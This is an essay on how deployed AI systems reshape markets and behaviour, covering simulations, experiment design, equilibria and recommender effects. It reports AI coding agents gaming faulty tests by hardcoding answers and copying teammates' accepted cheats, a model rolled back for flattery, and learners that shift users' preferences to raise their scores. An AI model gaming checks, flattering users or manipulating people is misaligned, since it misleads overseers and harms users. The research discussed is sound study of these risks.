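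The method became known in the early 1970s through Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, explain why many social scientists later lost interest. Modellers often chose rules by intuition, and a model with many adjustable numbers can fit almost any data. Even a good fit shows only that a mechanism could have produced the pattern, since different rules can lead to the same result.

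The problem also affects simulations of financial markets, where data are plentiful. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, point out that modellers often check only whether a simulation reproduces general features of real prices. Platt and Gebbie tried to calibrate a simple trading model to actual transactions and found that this check could be inadequate.

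### Simulating a system before its release

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates how a deployed system might affect fairness between groups over time. A developer enters the design options, a measure of fairness, and a model of how people's circumstances change after each decision. In its lending example, repaying a loan raises a credit score and defaulting lowers it, but the developer may not know by how much. So FairSense tries many combinations of design options and possible effects, runs each one repeatedly, and uses regression to find which inputs matter most.

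The lending study covered 768 combinations and 6,844 simulated histories. The bank's lending policy explained 77% of the variation in long-run unfairness. A profit-maximising policy led to smaller gaps in approval rates between Black and white applicants than one that aimed to give creditworthy applicants in both groups an equal chance. This can happen because a more generous policy also approves people who later default, and their lower scores then count against them.

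Two other studies had different results. In one, on software that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction, the choice of machine-learning model explained 97% of the variation. In the other, on predictive policing, the number of incidents police discover outside predicted hotspots was the most important input and explained 69% of the variation. The average measure of uneven patrols rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over the policing simulation.

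These percentages depend on which options and ranges the researchers entered. The lending study compared only two policies, for example, and a third might have changed the ranking. The researchers didn't validate the results against real deployments. The results agreed with earlier mathematical models of lending and policing, including the police urn, but those models make many of the same assumptions.

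### System dynamics

System dynamics models totals instead of individuals. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of sellers with agents. Flows, such as sign-ups and cancellations, change a stock. Modellers connect stocks and flows in reinforcing and balancing loops and pay particular attention to delays.

Suppose that for every dollar an agent adds to a seller's daily profit, 1% of all sellers sign up each month. If the agent reduces profit, sellers cancel at the same rate. When sellers act on current profits, adoption rises from 0 to 30%, then 39%, 44% and 46%, and levels off at 50%.

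If sellers act on profit figures that are two months old, adoption reaches 99% in month 4 because they are still reacting to the high profits of the first adopters. It falls to 35% by month 11, then rises and falls around 50% in smaller and smaller swings. The equilibrium is the same, but a software firm that expanded in month 4 would soon lose most of its customers.

Moosavihaghighi, in *System Dynamics Analysis of AI’s Socioeconomic Impact*, applies system dynamics to the whole US economy. In one of the model's reinforcing loops, AI investment raises productivity and profits, which pay for more AI. In a balancing loop, automation raises unemployment, consumers spend less, and firms cut back on AI investment.

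The model reproduces investment, wealth, unemployment and inequality from 2000 to 2024 with average errors below 3%. Yet it forecasts that yearly US investment in AI will grow only from $104 billion in 2024 to $152 billion in 2035, after growing about 27-fold in the previous 24 years. That forecast already looks far too low. Modellers can adjust feedback loops and delays until a model matches past data, so a close fit is weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

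### Populations of language-model agents

The newest family of simulations replaces hand-written rules with a language model that is given a role and a goal in ordinary language. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where AI agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and pay. The best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but only when search worked ideally. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. If customers' agents behaved like this and half of sellers replied instantly, those sellers could win much of the trade even with worse products.

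Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to a real market. Claude agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 employees, who had no say once trading began. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. People with Haiku rated their deals as just as fair as people with Opus did.

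In the sellers example, this is like measuring the difference between the two profit columns in a single row of the table. It shows that people have a reason to switch to the stronger agent, but not what would happen next, because nobody could switch. The employees also never carried out the deals from the mixed runs, since they exchanged goods only from a run in which everyone had Opus.

Struski and colleagues ran Smith's auction ten times with each of three language models. None of the markets converged as well as Smith's did with human traders. The market that came closest used GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models. By the fifth round its prices were typically 11.7% away from equilibrium, and it realised 91% of the possible gains from trade. Agents running on the larger GPT-5.4 made only two to four trades per round on average, because they kept improving their offers by a cent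 instead of accepting a deal. An equilibrium model that predicts human markets well may therefore fail when AI agents do the trading.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A threshold model like Granovetter's requires an estimate of how strongly each person responds to what others are doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured something similar for AI agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording its design and analysis before running it.

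Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at passing particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing the expected answer into the code.

Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Harder problems might have both put more cheats in the record and made agents more likely to copy them, so the experiments in which Vaid planted the record are better evidence of cause and effect.

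| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In Granovetter's terms, nearly all the gpt-5.6-luna agents had a threshold of zero or one, so a single accepted cheat could lead a whole team to cheat. The 44% starting rate is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team's instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when only that sentence was added to their instructions.

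An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. With one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Cheating was still rising when the experiment ended, so the final level is unknown. On a different programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

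Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and nobody yet knows whether sales agents would likewise copy a rival's misleading advertisement after a platform approved it.

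### Several equilibria and no rule for choosing

The sellers example has one equilibrium because the agent becomes less valuable as more rivals adopt it. Suppose instead that customers shop through AI assistants that deal only with other agents. The sales agent still costs $60 a day, but now it brings in an extra 120 × s dollars. If no one adopts it, each seller earns $90, and a single adopter would lose money on it. If everyone adopts it, each earns $150, and a seller who dropped it would lose $60.

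Both patterns are equilibria, and half is the tipping point between them. Below half, agents lose money and sellers cancel, while above it the remaining sellers sign up. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one the market reaches, so a free trial or a badly timed launch could decide it.

Trivedi and colleagues call the set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium its basin of attraction. If a deployment moves the system from one basin to another, its equilibrium selection risk is the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one, so the risk is positive when the deployment lowers welfare. It also depends on how one measures welfare, since a change can raise total income while hurting the poorest.

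Modellers have two partial ways to predict which equilibrium a society will reach. They can simulate the path from present conditions, or they can look for stochastically stable equilibria, the ones where a system spends most of its time when people occasionally make random mistakes. But in some models, the time needed to reach such an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of people, so a society could spend decades in a bad equilibrium that isn't stochastically stable.

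### The cost of computing equilibria

Equilibria can also be hard to find. With 100 sellers who each have two options, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of choices. In 2009 Constantinos Daskalakis and two co-authors proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a large class for which computer scientists don't expect an efficient general method. The result casts doubt on equilibrium as a prediction, because real sellers would have to solve the same problem by trial and error.

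However, the proof concerns the hardest cases. The problem is much easier when sellers are similar, because only the share of adopters matters and one equation is enough. Modellers also don't always have to assume that the parties have already reached an equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2015 study of advertising auctions that estimated what advertisers were willing to pay by making the weaker assumption that they learn with little regret.

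Developers often avoid the difficulty by treating everyone else as a fixed part of the environment, which restores the assumption that caused the gap.

### Unknown responses and unrealistic people

No one can measure how a market will respond to an agent it has never had. A small trial can't show this, and Trivedi and colleagues argue that historical data can't either, because a capable new system creates situations that have never occurred.

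She and colleagues reply that a model can be useful before anyone knows the exact numbers. In the sellers example, a developer could vary how fast sellers react and how old their information is, and learn that the delay affects the path of adoption more than its final level. The developer would then know what to monitor after release and could update the model as real data arrived. This approach works only for responses that someone thought to include in the model.

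Language models have learned from a vast record of human behaviour, so they seem to offer a shortcut for simulating people, but small changes in wording can alter the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the same self-interested character in plain prose, a list or a table. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while another model's rate changed by only 1 point.

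Larooij and Törnberg add that language models exaggerate stereotypes and may repeat events from their training data instead of simulating them. Many studies in their review judged simulations only by whether they seemed believable.

Ye and colleagues propose testing more variations when more depends on the answer, with the strictest tests for simulations that guide policy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) discusses hybrid models, which use fixed rules for some behaviour and a language model for the rest.

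The objection matters less when the sellers being modelled are AI agents. Struski and Vaid were studying how the agents behave, so their results don't depend on the agents resembling people. But their findings apply to particular models, and the models used in a market can change much faster than its sellers.

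## Why engineers leave these effects out, and how to put them back

Since the 1950s, researchers have been able to model parties that respond to one another. Yet most developers still train and test AI systems as if deploying them won't change how anyone else behaves. Some of their reasons for this are better than others.

In the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind gives an everyday example of what engineers leave out. Tables are scarce in a popular part of London, so an AI assistant books several restaurants for the same evening and later cancels all but one. This works for a single diner, but if every assistant does it, restaurants start charging for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone. Free cancellation had worked because few diners thought extra bookings were worth the effort, and nobody noticed this until software removed the effort.

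### Assumptions in the methods

Trivedi and colleagues trace the problem to three assumptions in standard machine learning:

- Exogeneity means that the system's behaviour doesn't affect the process that generates its data. Restaurants keep the same cancellation rules however the assistant books.
- Stationarity means that conditions after release match those in the training data. Last year's free cancellation still applies next year.
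- Singleton framing means that one system acts and everyone else is part of the scenery. Other diners' assistants appear only as tables that happen to be full.

They call this approach solipsistic, after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists. Companies follow it throughout development, when they pretrain a model on a fixed collection of text, adjust it to satisfy a fixed reward model (a program that scores answers), and compare its results on fixed tests.

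For many tasks the assumptions are harmless. Proving a theorem doesn't change mathematics, and Trivedi and colleagues expect ordinary methods to keep working in narrow domains. Whole research fields are devoted to systems that adapt to one another, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain the omission. Critics complain that this work has little influence on how companies train their leading models.

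### Benchmarks that do not react

An evaluation consists of a set of test situations and a rule for scoring what the system does in them. It is static if the situations stay the same whichever system is tested. Adding languages, tasks or simulated users broadens the evaluation but leaves it static. On a fixed set of booking problems, an assistant that reserves ten tables would probably score better than one that reserves two, because no restaurant in the test changes its rules in response.

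Fixed tests have the advantage of giving every system the same questions. If simulated restaurants reacted to each assistant, two assistants would effectively take different tests, and their scores would be hard to compare. Buyers and researchers want to rank systems, so developers have good reason to keep using fixed tests, even though these tests can't detect this kind of harm.

### The boundary around the code

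Programmers manage complexity through abstraction. They describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five traps that this habit creates when software enters a social setting:

| Trap | The mistake |
|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out people or institutions that help determine the outcome |
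| Portability | Reusing a tool in a setting that it doesn't suit |
| Formalism | Replacing a disputed idea, such as fairness, with a formula |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it |
| Solutionism | Never asking whether technology is the right answer |

Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Suppose it recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges accept every release recommendation for the first group but reject a quarter of those for the second, then 60% of the first group and 45% of the second go free. The software still passes its fairness test because the test measures only its recommendations.

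The ripple effect trap concerns how judges change as they get used to the scores. Some may defer to a number that looks rigorous, while others may resent it. The scores may also change what judges think sentencing is for. A risk score measures how dangerous someone is, so judges could give less weight to rehabilitation and other aims that have no score.

Nobody can model an entire court system, so engineers have to draw a boundary somewhere. Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element, such as the judge. Even this modest request conflicts with what programmers learn to value, since code that works anywhere is more useful than code that fits one courthouse.

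*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the same five traps to AI safety research and concludes that the field considers ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner". Performative prediction is open to the same criticism, because its sensitivity ε measures how much people's data change but not whether judges have come to think differently about punishment.

### Late effects that fall on other people

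Some responses to a change appear only after the developer has stopped measuring. In *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024) examined past experiments on a ride-sharing platform and found that in 68% of cases the estimated effect changed sign as the treatment continued. Surge pricing, for example, puts riders off at once, but it also attracts drivers, which shortens waiting times and brings riders back. A team that measured the effect too early would conclude that the change had failed.

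Other effects fall on people whose outcomes the developer doesn't measure. The extra bookings hurt restaurants and diners who don't have an assistant, while the assistant's users give it five stars.

Responsibility is also hard to assign inside a company. Xiong and colleagues note that several product teams may be testing changes in the same city at once, so even a visible shift in the market is hard to trace to one team. Companies' testing tools also reflect their priorities. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues observed in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) that most of these tools could assign a new feature to individuals but not to whole groups.

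### What an ordinary A/B test misses

In an A/B test, a company gives a new feature to a random selection of users and compares them with the rest. Holtz and Aral (2020), in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments*, explain that the company usually wants to know the difference between the average outcome if everyone had the feature and the average if nobody did. Neither situation occurs in the test, so comparing the two groups is a good substitute only if one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, an assumption statisticians call no interference.

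Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 similar jobs, so 10% of them succeed. An AI tool improves applications so much that employers are three times as likely to choose someone who used it, but the number of jobs stays the same.

| People with the tool | Hiring rate with it | Hiring rate without it | Difference in an A/B test | Total hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | – | 100 |
| 250 | 20% | 6.7% | 13.3 points | 100 |
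| 500 | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 100 |
| 750 | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | – | – | 100 |

When half the people in the test get the tool, it raises their hiring rate from 10% to 15% and lowers everyone else's from 10% to 5%. The test shows a gain of 10 points, twice what users gained, because the comparison group lost 5 points. Giving the tool to everyone would not change the overall hiring rate.

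A larger or smaller trial wouldn't fix this. Even if only one person lacked the tool, that person's chance of getting a job would be about 3.3%, against 10% for everyone else. A better tool would make the error larger. If employers were nine times as likely to choose its users, an even split would produce hiring rates of 18% and 2%, and the company would measure a 16-point gain even though the town still had 100 jobs.

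*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a real experiment close to this setting, with 480,948 people who were joining an online job platform. Half got software that corrected and improved their writing, and they were 8% more likely to be hired than the other half. The researchers say they can't measure how many of those jobs came at other people's expense. They expect the number to be small, partly because newcomers compete with established workers. But those workers were outside the experiment, so any jobs they lost would not appear in either group's results.

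A fixed number of jobs is the extreme case. Clearer applications might also help employers fill posts that would otherwise stay empty, in which case part of the gain would be real. Measuring how much of the gain is real requires a different kind of experiment.

### Randomising whole markets

A cluster-randomised experiment assigns a treatment to whole groups of people who mostly affect others in their own group. If everyone in half of a country's towns got the application tool and nobody in the other half did, 10% of applicants would find work in both sets of towns. The experiment would correctly show no effect, provided that few people applied for jobs outside their own town.

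*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used a more elaborate version to study job-search help in France. The government paid private agencies to counsel young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets to have 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible people offered counselling, then randomly chose who got the offers. They could then compare people who got no offer in areas where others did with similar people in areas where nobody got one.

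After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas without one. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported that figure as the benefit. But people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than those in areas with no programme. Compared with having no programme, the offer therefore improved people's chances by only about 0.4 points. According to J-PAL, the researchers' own network, the gains had disappeared after a year. In the most competitive job markets, the loss among people without an offer reached 7.7 points.

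The 2.1-point loss is uncertain because it passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. Crépon and colleagues also couldn't show that losses grew as more people got offers, which one would expect if everyone were competing for the same jobs. The study may have been too small to detect such an increase. It also had no data on less educated job seekers, who may also have lost jobs to the graduates.

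Online markets have the same problem. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, ran two experiments at once on Airbnb to test a higher fee. They grouped listings that guests tend to consider together, then assigned the fee listing by listing in a quarter of the groups and to whole groups in the rest. At least a fifth of the fall in bookings that the listing-by-listing test measured was an error. Guests who avoided a listing with the higher fee often booked a cheaper one nearby, which raised bookings in the comparison group. This didn't require hosts to do anything, and only about a fifth of them looked at another listing in their area during a month.

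The main drawback of these designs is lower precision. People in one town share the same local economy, so 1,000 people in ten towns are closer to ten independent observations than to 1,000. *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing* (Wu and Schmierer, 2024) describes the same trade-off at Airbnb, where the experiments that best limit interference are also the least able to detect small effects.

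### Switching a market on and off

A switchback experiment uses one market and alternates between the old and new versions over time. Google's test of alternative driving routes on alternate days had this design, and Lyft, DoorDash and Amazon also use switchbacks. A town might have the job-application tool in some months and not in others, and each month would end with the same number of hires.

Switchbacks are difficult because effects carry over from one period to the next. Drivers who came out for surge pricing don't all leave as soon as it ends. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) proves that under its model of carryover, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than 1/T^(1/3), where T is the length of the experiment. Halving the error takes at least eight times as long, compared with four times in a simple experiment without carryover. Discarding the data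 from just after each switch helps considerably. Xiong and colleagues found that intervals of random length, on average twice as long as the platform's usual ones, reduced the mean squared error by a third.

Switchback experiments don't suit some changes. Guests may visit Airbnb for weeks before booking, and *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) rules out switchbacks for major changes to an app's interface. A company also can't switch a skill, a law or a career choice back and forth every hour. Market-level experiments are the best available evidence on equilibrium effects, but they mostly capture responses that take hours or months.

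### The case for leaving responses out

A system with few users barely changes its surroundings. If one applicant in 1,000 has the tool, that person's chance of getting a job rises from 10% to about 30%, and each other applicant's falls by about 0.02 percentage points. A developer can treat the job market as fixed and still predict the user's result almost perfectly. But this assumption misestimates the effect on welfare, because the other 999 applicants' losses add up to the same 20 points that the user gained.

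Frequent retraining is also often sufficient when people respond weakly to a model's predictions. But it works by correcting predictions that have become inaccurate, so it wouldn't help with the job-application tool, which makes no inaccurate predictions and does exactly what its users want.

A more radical defence is that nobody can predict how a society will respond, so trying is wasted effort. Trivedi and colleagues agree that prediction is very hard, and point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts. That difficulty also counts against some of their own proposals, since a simulated test has to assume something about how people will respond.

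Still, not knowing exactly how people will respond is a poor reason to assume they won't, and the general direction is often easier to predict than the details. Restaurants that lose most of their bookings will do something about cancellations. Selbst and colleagues say some ripple effects are well known, such as groups using a new technology to gain power over one another. When two hospitals got CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who would operate them and interpret the images. Selbst and colleagues advise studying the situation first, and perhaps not deploying the system at all, when even the direction is unclear and the stakes are high.

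The final objection is that AI has not yet caused a systemic collapse. Trivedi and colleagues reply that serious harm has already occurred, citing political polarisation, pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, and the brief stock-market crash of May 2010. None of these was a collapse, and the evidence that AI was responsible is stronger for some than for others. Their better reply is that waiting for proof also has drawbacks.

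### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses, habits and laws depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The dilemma supports early restrictions less clearly than Trivedi and colleagues imply, because a government that acts early is guessing and may block something useful. Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, which is a reason to limit how quickly people come to depend on a system while its effects are still unclear.

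AI makes the timing harder because a company can update a model in days, while workers need years to learn a profession and legislatures may need years to pass a law. Everything that people have built around the software also becomes hard to change, even though the software itself is unusually easy to replace.

### When scale and capability make the simplification fail

The number of people who use a system matters more than the size of the company that makes it. Thousands of small firms whose agents run on the same model can move a market together, even if each firm is right that its own agent has almost no effect. Treating the market as fixed is also riskier near a tipping point.

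Greater capability makes the problem worse when it gives other people a stronger reason to respond. An assistant that occasionally finds a second table doesn't threaten restaurants, but one that can reserve every free table in the city forces them to act. This is the basis of Trivedi and colleagues' central argument. They define cooperation as the process through which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones. A "solipsistic superintelligence" would be extremely good at tasks in a world that stays the same, so it would quickly exploit, and so disrupt, other people's habits. They conclude that such a system is unlikely to be cooperative.

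Trivedi and colleagues give two answers to the objection that a superintelligence would see the response coming. First, each party has to model how the others model it, and this chain has to stop somewhere. Second, a correct prediction wouldn't give a system the right to decide for everyone else. People need a way to object, and they often know things about their own lives that the system doesn't.

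The first answer isn't enough, because foreseeing the restaurant problem takes only one step. But foresight wouldn't solve the problem. An assistant that expects cancellation fees next month still does best for its user by booking five tables tonight, since other assistants will do so anyway. A more intelligent assistant would have the same incentive. This supports the paper's conclusion about systems that serve a single user or firm, however they were trained. An assistant trained among rivals that adapt might even learn to book tables faster.

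Competition sometimes removes uncooperative systems when the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish bad behaviour. These conditions may not hold for AI agents, because an agent may be anonymous and its owner can replace it under a new name. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to design rules and reputation systems along with the agents. One such rule is a cancellation fee, which makes a person who books five restaurant tables pay for the four that stay empty.

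### Tests with counterparties that adapt

A dynamic evaluation lets the test situations depend on the system being tested. To evaluate the booking assistant, a developer could simulate restaurants that lose money on cancellations and can change their rules. The assistant would book tables for a month of simulated evenings, the restaurants would adjust, and the process would repeat. The score would reflect how many diners, including those without an assistant, got tables after everyone had adapted.

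Trivedi and colleagues set several requirements. The counterparties must respond strategically and should behave as real people or firms do. The developer has to decide how many steps ahead the counterparties think and what kind of equilibrium to look for. Results also have to be comparable between systems, which might mean testing each one many times against the same starting population.

Researchers already use parts of this approach. Google DeepMind's Melting Pot places agents among other agents in social situations, and some safety tests include an opponent. But the opponent usually follows a script, and most red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, consists of single attempts or batches of them. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that no existing method meets all their requirements, and they leave open whether simulated populations respond as real ones would. Leibo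 expects such simulations to improve as AI does, because better models should make more realistic participants. That is plausible, though a more capable model isn't necessarily better at imitating people.

The most convincing way to check a simulation would be to publish its forecast before a release and compare it with the results of a market-level experiment afterwards. Until developers do this regularly, dynamic evaluation is more useful for finding possible problems than for estimating their size.

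### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose a written record called a Reward Report, which covers a system through its updates, whereas the more common model card describes a model at one point in time. A Reward Report records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that goal, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong.

For the job-application tool, the report might state that the goal is to raise users' hiring rate and that the designers assume non-users won't lose jobs. It would list a fall in hiring among non-users as evidence against that assumption, and say who will check for it and on what date. This gives someone responsibility for looking for effects on outsiders, which otherwise nobody has.

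Gilbert and colleagues provide example Reward Reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. These examples show that the format can describe very different systems, but not that companies using it notice harm sooner or act on it. A company could complete a report without changing its product. The proposal would be stronger if regulators or customers could see the reports and ask why a check never took place.

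### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a system to a few users first, watches what happens and then expands access. If something goes wrong, it restores the previous version. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, mainly to watch for misuse. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, even though A/B tests before the release had looked good.

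The second case shows that rollback works for a fault that users notice quickly. Equilibrium effects are harder to catch this way, because they may not appear until many people have the system. A company that expanded the navigation app from 1% to 5% to 20% of the 4,000 drivers would have seen good results at every stage.

Rollback also restores only the software. Restaurants that have introduced cancellation fees may keep them after the assistant is gone, and a firm that has dismissed its experienced staff can't get them back by reverting the software. A company therefore has to pause between stages long enough to see how others respond, which is difficult when competitors are releasing similar systems.

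Choosing the order of release at random would make the early stages much more informative. A company could start with whole towns, as in the French study, and track people who don't use the product. With the job-application tool, it would learn from the first few towns that users were delighted and that employment hadn't changed.

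## When influencing people raises a system's score

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning users' habits or by steering users towards more predictable ones. Both count equally towards the score, though the developer may have wanted only the first. Similarly, a chatbot trained on users' ratings can get better ratings by agreeing with people than by correcting them.

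*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. On a news site, articles can change what readers like or who the readers are. For instance, inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away and leave a more predictable audience. Such shifts aren't always harmful. A car's collision warning system changes the data it learns from by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

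### Losing clicks this week to gain more next week

Suppose a news app shows a reader 100 stories a week for two weeks. At first, the reader clicks on 40% of science stories and 36% of crime stories. But after a week of crime stories, the reader likes them more and clicks on 50% of them.

| Stories in both weeks | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 40 | 40 | 80 |
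| Crime | 36 | 50 | 86 |

If training counts only the current week's clicks, the app shows science stories, because 40 clicks is more than 36. If training counts both weeks equally, the app starts with crime stories and ends up 6 clicks ahead. With a weight γ on the second week, crime stories win when 36 + 50γ > 40 + 40γ, which is when γ > 0.4. An engineer might choose γ for technical reasons without realising that it determines whether the app changes readers' tastes.

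The clicks don't show whether the reader is better off. A music service that introduced someone to jazz could produce the same numbers.

Counting only the current week removes the reward for changing tastes, but tastes may change anyway. If the reader had started out clicking on 41% of crime stories, the short-sighted app would also have shown crime stories, and the reader's taste for them would still have grown as a by-product of getting what they already wanted.

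### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present when some behaviour would raise the score. They call it hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited training, and revealed otherwise. For example, a model could raise its test score by memorising the test questions, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the questions out of its training data.

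Ignoring next week's clicks hides the news app's incentive to influence readers, but developers can reveal it again when they compare versions of a model and keep the best. Suppose a company runs 20 short-sighted versions, and one happens to show crime stories in the first week and gets the most clicks over two weeks. If the company picks the version to copy by its two-week total, it will copy that one, even though it trained none of them to consider the second week.

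Automating this selection is a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The researchers built two small tests in which a learner could give something up now to gain later, a trade they wanted it to avoid.

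In one test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes the other number's variance from the next round's error.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point, so always cooperating earns more (0 points a round) than always defecting (−0.5). Because training counted only the current round, the agent was supposed to defect.

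Without meta-learning, the learners almost always behaved as intended. With population-based training and the same score, they often gave up current reward to improve later rounds, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

Selection over several rounds explains part of this, but cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every round. This is likely because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already receiving the benefit when agents are compared. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, made the same mistake without any meta-learning. It ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point that the researchers had set up to allow it.

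### Swapping environments between learners

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of its environment after every step. In the news app, two versions would trade readers after the first week, and each would then show its new reader whatever that reader liked most. A version that began with crime stories would get 36 clicks, then 40 from a reader who still preferred science, or 76 in total. The other version would get 40 clicks, then 50 from the reader who now liked crime, or 90 in total. The extra clicks gained by changing a reader's taste would go to the other version, so selection would no longer favour changing tastes.

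In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in a third experiment, which simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, they caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained without it. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up almost the whole audience. Swapping probably failed because each copy's users had drifted in a different direction, so what a recommender had learned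 about one audience no longer applied to the next.

The researchers designed this simulation so that recommendations would change people, so it can't show how much real ones do.

### What recommenders do to real users

Field experiments have found clearer effects on what people watch and follow than on what they believe. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. Participants watched up to five real videos on a political issue such as gun control, choosing each one from four recommendations. Some got recommendations mostly from the same side as their last video, while others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. *Algorithmic recommendations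 have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), which describes the first three experiments, cautions that a single viewing session can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on especially susceptible people.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president from 33% to 41%. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 20% to 25%. Partisanship and hostility between parties didn't change.

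Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although about three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment. One reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. This might also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which only tested switching the algorithm off, found no political effects. However, X's default was the algorithmic feed, so people on the chronological one had mostly chosen it and may have reacted differently from other users.

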